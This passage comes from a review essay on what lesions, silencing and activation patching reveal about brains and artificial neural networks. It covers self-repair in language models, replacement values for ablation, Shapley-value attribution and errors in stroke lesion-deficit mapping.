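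In the second experiment it did, but the network no longer predicted the differences between sites. This does not contradict the first result, because with only nine sites, an observed correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.7. The second monkey's signals had become too poor for it to take part, and surgeons have since removed both animals' implants, so the team cannot repeat either experiment with them.

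Mehrer and colleagues name declining signal quality as their main limitation, because it prevented further tests that might have shown both results in a single experiment. They also acknowledge that they did not compare their chosen sites and images with random ones. This comparison matters most for the second experiment, where the generator built each row of images from the chosen site's own recorded responses. Stimulating almost any site with clear preferences might therefore have pushed choices in the same direction, even without the network. The correlation in the first experiment is better evidence for the model because it depends on predicting differences between sites. But a simpler measure, such as how strongly each site responded to its row of images, might have predicted the shifts just as well.

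Stimulation could also affect choices by changing general alertness. Mehrer and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they consider it unlikely because trials with and without current were randomly mixed and they know of no evidence that stimulating IT changes alertness.

The team also translated the network's activity into pictures to suggest what stimulation might look like to the animal. Simulated current in a face-selective patch added a second face to a picture of a cat and turned a fruit into a human face. Similarly, a patient with epilepsy had reported faces appearing on whatever the patient was looking at when doctors stimulated a face-selective region. But the network's clearest examples used a simulated current of 1,000 microamps, 20 times what the monkeys received. The monkeys' choices between two images also cannot show whether they saw a face.

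### Image-dependent effects and silencing

The formula for the current gives the same change in activity whatever the animal is looking at, but a real brain's response may vary with the image. *How does the macaque brain detect optogenetic perturbation of inferotemporal neurons?* (2026) reports that monkeys' ability to notice stimulation of IT depends on the image they are viewing and is worst with no image. One possible reason is that connections within IT suppress the disturbance when the area is otherwise quiet. The topographic networks described here could not reproduce this mechanism, because they are feedforward and have no connections between units of the same layer. Mehrer and colleagues do not settle whether a current should add a fixed amount to each unit's activity or multiply the activity already there.

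Silencing offers a more detailed test than stimulation, because researchers can compare a whole pattern of deficits. *Selective behavioral deficits from focal inactivation of primate inferior temporal (IT) cortex* (Rajalingham, Lee and DiCarlo, 2018) reports that using muscimol to silence different regions of IT, each only millimetres across, caused different deficits in object recognition. A topographic network matched to the same animal should predict the deficits caused by silencing each region. Mehrer and colleagues tested only stimulation, so the evidence that these networks can predict the effects of silencing IT still comes mainly from the comparison with published results.

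The closest recent work on silencing concerns other parts of the cortex. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (2026) describes recurrent networks reconstructed from recordings made during a task in which a touch to a whisker precedes a sound. Experimenters usually silence cortex with light by activating inhibitory neurons, which then suppress their neighbours. These networks can simulate that process at different moments in the task because they have separate excitatory and inhibitory populations. Most goal-driven networks have no inhibitory population, so researchers have to lower the units' activity directly, as they do when they lesion a model, and assume that the drug or the light has the same effect in the brain.

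## Why a deficit does not reveal a function

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) lesioned a simulated processor whose design engineers already understand completely. They simulated every transistor in the processor of an early Atari games console while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They then removed each of the 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two.

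The processor's transistors form small circuits that perform operations such as adding two binary digits, and none of them is specific to a particular game. Suppose one transistor passes on the carry when a sum runs over into the next digit. Without it, only games that need this carry while starting up will fail to start. If Donkey Kong is the only game that fails, someone might call this the Donkey Kong transistor, as if its function were to run that game. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more by making the processor repeat a single arithmetic operation, because a deficit would then have pointed to that operation. They add that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to find a behaviour that engages only one aspect of a brain.

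The usual inference from a lesion is that removing part P impairs task X, so P performs X. It relies on several assumptions:

- X is a single operation that one part could perform.
- P contributes to X in particular, and not to everything the system does.
- Performance fell because the system lost P's contribution, and not because the lesion disturbed something else.
- The other parts go on working as they did before.

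Researchers also often infer that a part contributes nothing if removing it causes no deficit. The assumption about X fails for the Donkey Kong transistor because a game consists of many operations. The other assumptions can fail just as easily.

### Necessity and specificity

A part is necessary for a task if the task fails without it. It is sufficient if restoring that part alone brings the task back after wider damage. It is specific to a task if that task depends on it much more than other tasks do. A lesion tests only necessity, and only for the tasks that the experimenter tries. The 1,560 transistors that stopped every game are all necessary for Donkey Kong, but the power supply is too. An experimenter who ran only Donkey Kong could not distinguish these transistors from parts that only Donkey Kong needs.

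Testing several tasks helps, but the tasks may differ in difficulty. Suppose a lesion weakens a signal to 70 per cent of its normal strength. The lesion will disrupt a task that needs 80 per cent but not one that needs 50 per cent, even though both use the signal in the same way.

A double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs task X but not task Y and another impairs Y but not X, can't be explained by X simply being the harder task. Many neuropsychologists went further and concluded that the brain must have separate modules for X and Y.

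Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, showed that a double dissociation can arise without separate modules. The network learned to produce a word's meaning, as a set of semantic features, from its spelling. Concrete words had more features than abstract ones. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that this let concrete words make better use of the recurrent connections, so they depended less on the feedforward connections that carry information from the spelling. Lesions to the feedforward connections therefore hurt abstract words more, and lesions to the recurrent connections hurt concrete words more. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections, so the standard inference of one module for each kind would be wrong.

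Chance can also produce apparent double dissociations. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with only one mechanism, in which they were the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose 1,000 random lesions impair two tasks equally on average, and the difference between the two deficits follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. About 23 lesions will impair the first task by at least 20 points more than the second, and about 23 will do the opposite. Someone who reported one case of each would appear to have found two modules.

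The best protection against a spurious double dissociation is to report every lesion, not only the striking ones, as Rice and colleagues did with their stroke patients. In a network, an experimenter can repeat each kind of lesion with many random draws and compare the averages. If the double dissociation remains in the averages, the two tasks depend on the two parts to different degrees. Separate modules are one possible reason, and Plaut's network is an example of another.

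### Redundant and opposing parts

If either of two parts can support a task, removing one may cause no deficit. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, gives an example from eye movements. The frontal eye field, in the cortex, and the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, both connect directly to the circuits that move the eyes, and electrically stimulating either one makes the eyes jump. Animals that permanently lose one of them have trouble making eye movements only for a while, but the trouble persists if they lose both.

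To detect redundancy, an experimenter has to remove parts together. This quickly becomes impractical because the number of combinations doubles with each additional part, and 20 parts have more than a million. The Transmitter's *Trading places* notes that, in the worst case, the number of lesions needed to fully understand a circuit grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

A second lesion can reverse the effect of the first. In the 1960s, James Sprague removed the visual cortex on one side of cats' brains, and the cats stopped responding to objects in the opposite half of the visual field. When he then damaged the superior colliculus on the other side, the cats regained much of the response. Suppose two parts of the brain steer an animal with equal strength, one to the left and one to the right, so that their effects cancel and the animal walks straight. Removing the left-steering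 part makes the animal veer right, which suggests that this part is necessary for walking straight, yet the animal also walks straight when both parts are removed.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, point out that this "Sprague effect" also undermines double dissociations, which rely on lesioning one part at a time. In their small network, which played an arcade game, cutting one unit's connection to itself did more harm than removing the whole unit.

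### Effects at a distance

A lesion can also disturb parts of the brain that it leaves physically intact, an effect neurologists call diaschisis. *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex* describes an experiment in which researchers silenced part of a monkey's motor cortex with muscimol while recording from the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements. As soon as the monkey's grasp became impaired, neurons in the premotor cortex of both hemispheres changed their activity. The impairment might therefore come partly from the premotor cortex, even though the researchers did not inject the drug there.

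Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, tested whether such disturbances can make an area look necessary when it is not. They trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, and each rat developed its own precise sequence of paw movements. Injecting muscimol into the motor cortex of five trained rats severely disrupted both the timing and the movements, but earlier work had shown that rats can still perform this skill after permanently losing their motor cortex. The team then removed the motor cortex of the rat that had received the lowest dose. Ten days later, the rat performed as well as before, with the same movements and no practice in between.

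The team found the same conflict in zebra finches, whose song circuits are better understood. An area called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, an area essential for producing song. After the team destroyed Nif on both sides, the birds resumed singing two days later with their normal songs. When it silenced Nif with muscimol instead, the birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs broke down into something like the babbling of young birds, much as finches without HVC sing.

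To check whether the muscimol had leaked into HVC, the team injected the same dose slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, and the song did not change. A third of that dose in Nif itself still disrupted the song.

To find out what happened in the two silent days after a permanent lesion, the team destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current while recording from HVC. This worked in 4 of 11 birds. Activity in HVC collapsed at once and then recovered over several hours. Some of the birds' first songs were badly distorted, but by the second day both the songs and the pattern of HVC activity during song were back to normal. HVC's activity changed more in birds that lost more of Nif. Otchy and colleagues suggest that HVC neurons gradually adjusted their excitability to make up for the lost input, and a simulation showed that this could restore the song.

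The evidence is strongest for the finches, because the team recorded the disturbance in the downstream area. The explanation is less certain for the rats, because no one has identified the circuits that produce their skill. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* describes several other cases where sudden and permanent silencing gave conflicting results. An area has an instructive role if it supplies information that a behaviour uses, and a permissive role if it only keeps other areas able to work. According to *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, some researchers treat recovery after a permanent lesion as a sign of a permissive role. But recovery may also mean that another area has taken over, so neither method is always more reliable. Where possible, researchers should use both methods and record from the areas downstream.

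Lesioning an artificial network resembles sudden silencing, because the later layers do not adjust to the missing input the way HVC did. An experimenter could imitate that recovery by briefly retraining only the later layers' biases, which set how easily their units become active. If performance recovered, the lesioned units had probably supplied a background level of input rather than information the task needs.

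### Choosing the replacement activity

An experimenter who lesions a unit must still assign it an activity, because the next layer uses that value as input. The usual choice is zero, but zero can also affect the next layer. Suppose a unit's activity always lies between 8 and 10, and a unit in the next layer computes max(0, 5 − activity). The second unit's activity is then zero for every image. Setting the first unit to zero raises the second unit's activity to 5, so later layers receive a signal that never occurred in training.

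Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, therefore separate two causes of a deficit. Deletion is the loss of information about the current input. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which makes the network treat the input as a different one or process it in a way that it never processes anything. Only deletion reflects what the unit normally contributes, but every common replacement can also cause spoofing:

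| Replacement | What the next layer receives | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero for every image | Zero may be far outside the unit's normal range |
| Average | The unit's mean activity over many images | A unit that is usually either off or strongly active rarely has its average activity |
| Noise | The normal activity plus random numbers | Strong noise creates abnormal activity, and weak noise leaves information in place |
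| Resampled | The unit's activity for another image | The value is normal but may contradict the other units |

The effect of noise depends heavily on its strength. In language models, experimenters usually add noise to the numbers that represent the input words. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) used noise three times as large as the normal variation in those numbers. When the model had to complete a sentence with the right name, this noise reduced the probability of that name from 0.481 to 0.129. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a model may still find the right answer if the noise is slightly weaker.

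Average and resampled activity usually stay closer to the normal range. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) adds that these replacements delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. If an experimenter computes the average from photographs of dogs, the replacement still indicates a dog but not the breed. This helps test how a network tells breeds apart, but it would hide the unit's role in recognising dogs.

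An intervention can set each unit to a normal value and still produce an abnormal combination. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with two units whose joint activity in normal use always lies within a circle of radius 1. One image might produce (1, 0) and another (0, 1). Taking the first unit's activity from one image and the second unit's from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues found that three widely used interventions all pushed activity outside its normal distribution. This is harmless if the change doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate pathways that are inactive in normal use.

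Li and Janson estimated the size of the problem in GPT-2 small, an early language model, as it completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For each component, they searched for the constant activity that did the least damage. For the median component, this constant did 11.1 per cent as much damage as setting the activity to zero, 33.0 per cent as much as setting it to its average, and 17.7 per cent as much as resampling it. Like the other replacements, the best constant provides no information about the sentence, so their additional damage must come from spoofing. Common methods can therefore make a component look several times more important than it is. Using the best constant shows how well the model could do without the component's information, but finding it takes a separate search for every component and task.

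### Matched controls

A random lesion of the same number of units may disturb the network less than the real lesion. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) uses a control that matches the size of the disturbance exactly. MambaVision is an image network made partly of attention blocks and partly of Mamba blocks, which process an image's patches in sequence. Kousar and Zia replaced one block's output with its average and recorded how much this changed each number that the block passes on. For the control, they applied the same changes at the same place but shuffled which number received which change. For example, shuffling a change of (3, −1, 0) into (0, 3, −1) keeps its overall size, but the change no longer corresponds to what the block computed.

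In the smallest MambaVision model, removing a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. The shuffled control did almost exactly as much damage, with a plausible range for the average difference of −0.044 to +0.016 points. The deficits therefore depended mainly on where the disturbance entered the network. The method can detect the loss of specific information, because some real lesions in the attention-only network DeiT-Small did up to 4.2 points more damage than their controls. But removing individual MambaVision blocks did so little damage that there was little room for a difference.

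Removing all the blocks of one type together caused 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the sum of the deficits from removing each block separately. This was far more damage than shuffled changes to the same blocks caused. The blocks contribute specific information, but the network can compensate for the loss of any one of them.

### Self-repair

In some networks, later layers change what they do as soon as an earlier part is missing, although no weights change. Researchers call this self-repair. It differs from simple redundancy, in which the other parts work as before. Self-repair makes the lesioned part look less important than it normally is.

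McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, gave an early account of this kind of compensation in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They measured how much each layer directly raised the score of the model's preferred next token, then replaced one attention layer's output with its output for other texts. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the score, and some late layers that normally lower it did so less. For lesions in the middle of the model, these changes together made up for about 70 per cent of the drop in the score. Dropout could not be the cause, because the model had been trained without it.

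In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found self-repair after lesions to single attention heads in several families of models. They defined it as the difference between the expected and actual drop in the correct token's score. If a head directly adds 0.5 to that score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3. The amount varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

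Part of the self-repair came from a fixed step that rescales the model's activity before the output. Removing a head often reduces the overall size of the activity, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. If the remaining contributions add up to a score of 10, amplifying them by 2 per cent adds 0.2. Rushing and Nanda attributed perhaps 30 per cent of self-repair to this step and doubted that a single mechanism could explain the rest.

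Two studies from late 2026 suggest that much of what looks like a response to damage already happens in the intact model. One of them, *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026), found that in five of seven model families, neighbouring layers partly cancel each other's output on nearly every token. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted how much of it to cancel. A lesion to the first layer would therefore also leave the next layer with less to cancel, which would offset part of the loss.

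Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this idea with graded lesions. Four language models judged whether statements were true or false, and each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, the team found one or two units that accounted for more than half of the verdict. They then set these units to a range of values and expressed each value as a dose:

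*λ* = (*v* − *m*) / *h*

Here *v* is the value imposed on the unit, *m* is the midpoint between its normal activities for the two statements, and *h* is half the difference between those activities (current statement minus partner). A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes its distinction between true and false, and −1 gives it its normal activity for the partner statement.

Standard lesions produce very different doses for different statements. Suppose a unit's activity is 6 for a true statement and 2 for its false partner, and 12 and 8 for a second pair. Setting the unit to zero gives the first true statement a dose of −2 and the second a dose of −5. Replacing the unit's activity with 7, the average of the four values, gives doses of 1.5 and −1.5, which strengthens the signal for the first statement and reverses it for the second.

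Most of the later components that the team examined responded to the dose along a straight line:

contribution to the correct verdict = *own* + *γλ*

The constant *own* does not depend on the lesioned unit, and *γ* is negative for a component that opposes that unit. If *own* is 1 and *γ* is −3, the component contributes −2 in the intact model, 1 at a dose of 0, and 4 at a dose of −1. An experimenter who saw only the intact model and one lesion might think that the component had begun to compensate for the lesion, although the same rule gives its contribution at every dose. Of 81 components, 68 had a reliable slope *γ*, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between (*R*² of 0.65 to 0.91).

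This is good evidence that some self-repair is the release of a counterweight. However, it comes from a single true-or-false task, and the team chose components whose outputs promote or suppress words related to truth. They also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the effect in the cases they checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, so the importance of rescaling probably depends on the task and the component. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports that self-repair also occurs in models trained on tables of data, which can recover in later layers after a layer is removed. One of these models, however, did not usually recover from losing an early layer.

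Something similar can happen in the brain. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment in which researchers silenced the hippocampal cells that had been active while animals were in a place associated with cocaine. Previously quiet cells immediately became active and formed a different map of the place, and the animals lost their preference for it. The change in behaviour therefore involved the newly active cells as well as the silenced ones.

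An experimenter can measure self-repair in a network by lesioning a part twice, once normally and once with every later component held at its activity in the intact network. The second lesion shows the part's direct effect on the output, without compensation by later components. Graded lesions can also show whether a deficit appears only when a unit's activity is outside its normal range. Such a deficit is weak evidence of what the unit normally does.

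### Transplanting activity

Lesions test whether a part is necessary. To test whether it is sufficient, experimenters can copy its activity from one run of the network into another, which machine-learning researchers call activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter saves the model's activity for this sentence, runs the model on "The Louvre is in", and replaces one component's activity with the saved version. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", that component's activity is sufficient to change the answer. The two sentences share their language and grammar, so the test identifies the parts that process the landmark.

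The experimenter can also do the reverse by putting activity from the Louvre sentence into the Colosseum run. This is a lesion with a carefully chosen replacement, and it tests whether the original activity was necessary for "Rome". The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose A and B both feed into C, which produces the answer:

| | Disrupt A or B in a working network | Restore A or B in a disrupted network |
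|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | The answer is lost | The answer does not return |
| C needs either A or B | The answer survives | The answer returns |

Lesioning one unit at a time would miss both A and B if either is enough to produce C, and transplanting one at a time would miss both if C needs the two together. Doing both tests shows whether either unit is enough or both are needed.

Sufficiency is also easy to misread. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later unit combines the two words. Restoring the later unit alone brings back "Prize", but only because its saved activity already includes the information the attention head copied.

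A transplant can also succeed through a pathway that the network never normally uses. Grant and colleagues built a small network with three hidden units that outputs class A when the units' total activity is above zero. For real examples of class A, only the first or second unit is active. The researchers took an example of class B and added the average difference between the two classes to its activity. The network then output class A, but the entire signal came from the third unit, which had been silent for every real example. Experimenters can catch such cases by checking whether the intervention activates normally silent units.

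### What a controlled lesion establishes

Zhou and colleagues found that removing one unit severely impaired the network's recognition of waterfalls. Together with their comparison with random mixtures of units, this is good evidence that the network, with its weights fixed, relied on that unit to recognise waterfalls in the test photographs. The evidence would be stronger if the deficit also appeared when the unit's activity was replaced with average or resampled values instead of zero, and if shuffled changes of the same size did much less damage.

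Even then, the unit need not be a waterfall detector. It might respond to white vertical streaks, or keep the network from choosing a similar class. Its normal contribution might be larger than the deficit if later layers compensated for the loss, or smaller if the activity that replaced the unit's own pushed those layers toward a wrong answer. Copying the unit's activity from a waterfall photograph into the network's response to a dry cliff would help decide between these possibilities. If the network then classified the cliff as a waterfall without activating any normally silent units, the unit's activity would be sufficient to change the classification in that setting. An experimenter would still have to vary the streaks, the water and the cliff separately to find out which visual feature the unit supplies information about.

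## Lesioning many combinations of parts

Removing one part at a time may miss parts that can substitute for each other. Suppose a network has three parts, A, B and C, and works whenever C is intact along with at least one of A and B. Removing C stops it, while removing only A or only B has no effect. Single lesions would therefore suggest that only C matters, but the network also fails if A and B are both removed.

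The main remedy is to lesion the parts in many combinations and average each part's effect. Researchers usually do this with the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s as a way of sharing a group's winnings among its members. To apply it to a network, imagine lesioning every part and then restoring the parts one at a time. Each part gets credit for the change in performance when it returns, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

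*γ*ᵢ = (1 / *n*!) Σ [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of parts and *n*! the number of orders, and the sum runs over all of them. *S* is the set of parts restored before part *i* in a given order, and *v*(*S*) is the network's performance when only those parts are intact. In the example, performance is 1 if the network works and 0 if it doesn't:

| Order of restoration | Part that gets the credit |
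|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | C |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

C gets the credit in four of the six orders, so its value is 2/3. A and B get it once each, so each has a value of 1/6.

*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) lists four properties that only the Shapley value combines. The parts' values add up to the difference in performance between the intact network and a network with every part removed. Parts that contribute equally to every combination get equal values, and a part that never changes performance gets zero. If researchers add the scores from two tasks, each part's value for the total is the sum of its values for the two tasks.

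Calculating the value exactly is rarely practical, because *N* parts have 2^*N* combinations and usually even more orders (over 10^17 for 19 units). Researchers therefore average over a random sample of orders. In the example, 1,000 random orders would estimate A's value of 0.167 with a typical error of about 0.012. This error depends on how much A's credit varies between orders, so a larger network doesn't necessarily need more of them. Each order does take more measurements, though.

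*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) introduced a sampling method that finds the units with the largest Shapley values orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods. Removing the 30 highest-ranked convolutional units destroyed the accuracy of Inception-v3, a large image classifier, on ImageNet.

### A network that plays Space Invaders

Fakhar and Hilgetag compared single lesions with Shapley values in a network that played Space Invaders, an arcade game in which the player shoots descending aliens and dodges their fire. A separate network compressed each frame of the game to six numbers. The playing network received the numbers from two frames, because a single frame doesn't show which way a shot is moving. Each of its six output units stood for one action. An evolutionary algorithm developed the network by repeatedly mutating and recombining the best candidates, changing both their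 connections and their weights. The final network had 19 units and 51 connections.

The network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random actions and 1,652 for a person. Its score fell to 175 when the team fed it noise instead of the game and to 129 when they shuffled its weights. The network had therefore learned something about the game, though it still played poorly.

When Fakhar and Hilgetag removed one unit at a time, the largest deficits came from removing two of the input units, −1 and −9. Removing unit 0 had almost no effect. When they cut one connection at a time, the most damaging cut was to the connection from unit 0 to itself. This is puzzling because removing unit 0 also removes that connection, along with the unit's ten others.

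To estimate the Shapley values, the team sampled 1,000 orders of the units and 1,000 orders of the connections. This produced about 70,000 different combinations of lesions, and the network played 16 games with each. Unit 0 now ranked first, mainly because of its connection to itself. Unit −4 had a negative value, which the team traced to its connection to unit 0.

Unit 0 is the output unit for "no action", and input from unit −4 excites it. Normally, unit 0 also inhibits itself enough for the player to take other actions. Without this self-inhibition, unit 0 dominates and the player stops acting. Cutting the input from unit −4 as well lets the player act again, and removing unit 0 prevents the problem. This is an artificial version of the Sprague effect, in which a second lesion reverses the deficit from the first.

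A simplified version with only the two connections gives a score of 1 for normal play and 0 for a player that has stopped acting:

| Input from unit −4 | Unit 0's connection to itself | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 1 |
| Intact | Cut | 0 |
| Cut | Intact | 1 |
| Cut | Cut | 1 |

If the self-connection is restored first, the score stays at 1 throughout. If the input is restored first, the score falls from 1 to 0, and restoring the self-connection then raises it back to 1. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of +1/2 for the self-connection and −1/2 for the input. Single lesions would miss the input's harmful role, because cutting the input in the intact network doesn't change the score.

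To find pairs like this, Fakhar and Hilgetag calculated an interaction score. They took the Shapley value of the pair treated as one part and subtracted the value each member has when the other is lesioned. A positive score means the two contribute more together than separately, and a negative score means their contributions overlap. The score is +1 for the two connections in the simplified version and −1/2 for A and B in the first example. In the real network, the two connections to unit 0 had the strongest positive interaction. Fakhar and Hilgetag found other pairs in which a second lesion reversed a deficit, but their number depends on an arbitrary cut-off and on a smaller sample of 100 orders.

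Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions give a biased ranking. However, the intact network plays about as well without unit 0, so the unit's top rank by Shapley value doesn't mean that the network needs it. The unit's self-connection is useful mainly because another connection overexcites the unit, and Fakhar and Hilgetag note that evolution could have removed the harmful input instead. A single lesion measures how well an otherwise intact network does without a part, while the Shapley value measures how much the part adds on average when any of the others may be missing too. The right choice depends on whether researchers want to understand normal operation or the effects of widespread damage.

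The team also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between units' activity. Lesions that changed these correlations more tended to lower the score more, but the changes in correlation were unrelated to the Shapley values. The link with the score doesn't confirm the single-lesion ranking, because both measurements came from the same single lesions and neither could show what happens when two parts are missing.

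### Activity and contribution

A unit's activity can also be a poor guide to its contribution. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) calculated each unit's Shapley value at each moment of a network's output, which let them compare the unit's contribution over time with its activity.

In the first test, 30 waves fed into a single unit. When the unit simply added the waves, each wave's contribution was identical to the wave itself, and when the unit doubled the total, each contribution doubled. When the unit instead passed the total through tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, each wave's contribution also depended on the other waves. For example, with only two inputs, both equal to 1, the output is tanh(2), or 0.96, so each input contributes 0.48. If the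 second input is −1 instead, the output is 0 and the first input contributes 0.76, even though its own activity hasn't changed.

The main experiment used a recurrent network of 36 units that had learned to continue a chaotic sequence of numbers. The connections between these units were random and fixed, and training set only the weights from the units to the output. Three units had very similar activity, but the correlation between activity and contribution to the output was positive for one, negative for another and absent for the third. Unit 32 made a large contribution even though it was almost silent, with activity between −0.0003 and 0.007. These results contradicted the expectation of Fakhar and colleagues that activity would differ from contribution but still be a good indicator of it.

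The output weights explain part of the difference. For the unit with the largest weight, activity varied little but contribution varied a great deal, and the unit with the smallest weight showed the opposite. This pattern also appeared in 50 repetitions with different random starting points. The rest arises because removing a unit from a recurrent network changes the activity of the other units.

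When researchers fit a goal-driven model to a brain area with ridge regression, which penalises large weights, the fit would hardly use a unit as quiet as unit 32 unless they first rescaled all the units to a similar range. A network could therefore depend on a unit that contributes almost nothing to its fit to the brain area. The evidence comes mainly from one small network, although a second network trained to produce waves of different frequencies gave a similar result.

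### Larger networks and the limits of the score

Dixit and colleagues applied the method to Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts language model with eight groups of units, called experts, in each of its 32 layers. They lesioned whole experts, which reduced the problem to 256 parts, and tested the model on arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. Sampling 1,000 orders still took just under nine days on one graphics processor, even though they had reduced the precision of the model's weights and used only 30 problems for each type of arithmetic.

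One expert in the first layer was important for every task. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16 per cent from 87.8 per cent, while removing the other seven experts in that layer made little difference. The team then used the arithmetic values to choose which experts to remove for a different test, a set of school mathematics problems that the intact model solved about 65 per cent of the time. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts reduced accuracy by 14 per cent, and removing a single high-ranked expert reduced it by about as much. Removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero.

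The values therefore predicted which lesions would do the most damage on new problems. However, the comparison was between experts with high and low values, so it doesn't show whether lesioning one expert at a time would have identified the same experts. Lesioning each of the 256 experts once takes about a thousandth as many measurements as restoring them all in 1,000 different orders.

Inspecting the weights would take even less computation, but it isn't always reliable. In small networks that read handwritten digits, Dixit and colleagues compared each hidden unit's Shapley value with the average size of its weights. With about 50 hidden units and no penalty on large weights during training, the two were almost unrelated. Adding a penalty strengthened the correlation and made the network rely on fewer units. In a network with 200 hidden units, removing the 40 with the highest Shapley values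 reduced accuracy to chance if training had included a penalty, but only to 50 per cent if it hadn't.

Shapley values also depend on how the network behaves when it is badly damaged. A part is equally likely to return at any point in a random order, so about half of its credits come from networks missing at least half of the other parts. Setting units to zero causes abnormal activity, which is likely to be worse with many lesions at once, so researchers should check whether the ranking changes when units are set to average or resampled values instead.

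A unit's value also depends on the performance measure. Dixit and colleagues trained a network to generate pictures of faces and calculated how much each of its 1,987 convolutional units contributed to every pixel. When they removed a group of units that contributed to the teeth, the network still produced realistic faces, but with closed-lip smiles. Those units contributed a lot to particular pixels, but they might have had low values if the team had scored the faces' realism. Similarly, unit 32 contributed strongly to the numbers its network produced, but that doesn't show that it made them more accurate.

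Even a reliable Shapley value doesn't show what a part computes. Fakhar and Hilgetag had to trace unit 0's connections and watch its activity during play to find out why it mattered. The Shapley values had still narrowed the search to a few connections, which is useful in a large network.

### Lesions that nobody chooses

An experimenter can lesion any combination of units in a network model, but a stroke tends to damage neighbouring areas together because the same artery supplies them. Xu, Jha and Nachev (2018), in *The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping*, distinguish areas that are damaged together from areas that work together. They argue that ignoring which areas work together makes a map of the brain coarser but leaves it broadly correct, while ignoring which areas are damaged together can make the map put a function in the wrong place.

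Suppose an ability depends on area A, and damage to either its upper or its lower half causes a deficit. Area B plays no part in the ability, but it lies on the way to A, so every stroke that reaches A also damages B. Ten patients have damage to the upper half of A and ten to the lower half, and all 20 have the deficit. Another 20 patients have strokes elsewhere and no deficit. A researcher who tests each location separately will find damage to B in all 20 patients with the deficit, but damage to each half of A in only ten of them, so B will look like the critical area. Adding more patients with the same kinds of stroke will make this wrong conclusion look more certain.

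Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, measured the size of this error using brain scans from 581 stroke patients. They chose one voxel as the true location of an imaginary function and treated every patient whose lesion included that voxel as having lost the function. They ran the standard analysis, which tests each voxel separately, and measured the distance from the true location to the centre of the region the analysis identified. Across 90,469 voxels, the average error was 15.7 millimetres, enough to place a function in the wrong lobe. The errors followed the branches of the brain's arteries.

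Mah and colleagues also modelled visuospatial neglect, in which patients fail to notice things on one side of space. Some evidence links neglect to two separate areas, one in the frontal lobe and one in the parietal lobe. When they simulated a deficit caused by damage to either area, the standard analysis put the critical region in the temporal lobe, where an earlier study of real patients had also placed it. Frontal or parietal damage could therefore have produced the earlier study's result, though this doesn't prove that the study was wrong. A classifier that considered all the voxels together identified both areas.

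Pombo, Gray and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Variational Lesion-Deficit Mapping*, showed how the two kinds of link can combine. They simulated lesions on a small grid with three critical areas. When damage to any one area caused the deficit and the lesions pointed in random directions, testing each point separately found the areas. When the deficit depended on a more complicated combination of areas and the lesions' direction varied with their location, the same test identified a very different region.

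### Four methods and a known answer

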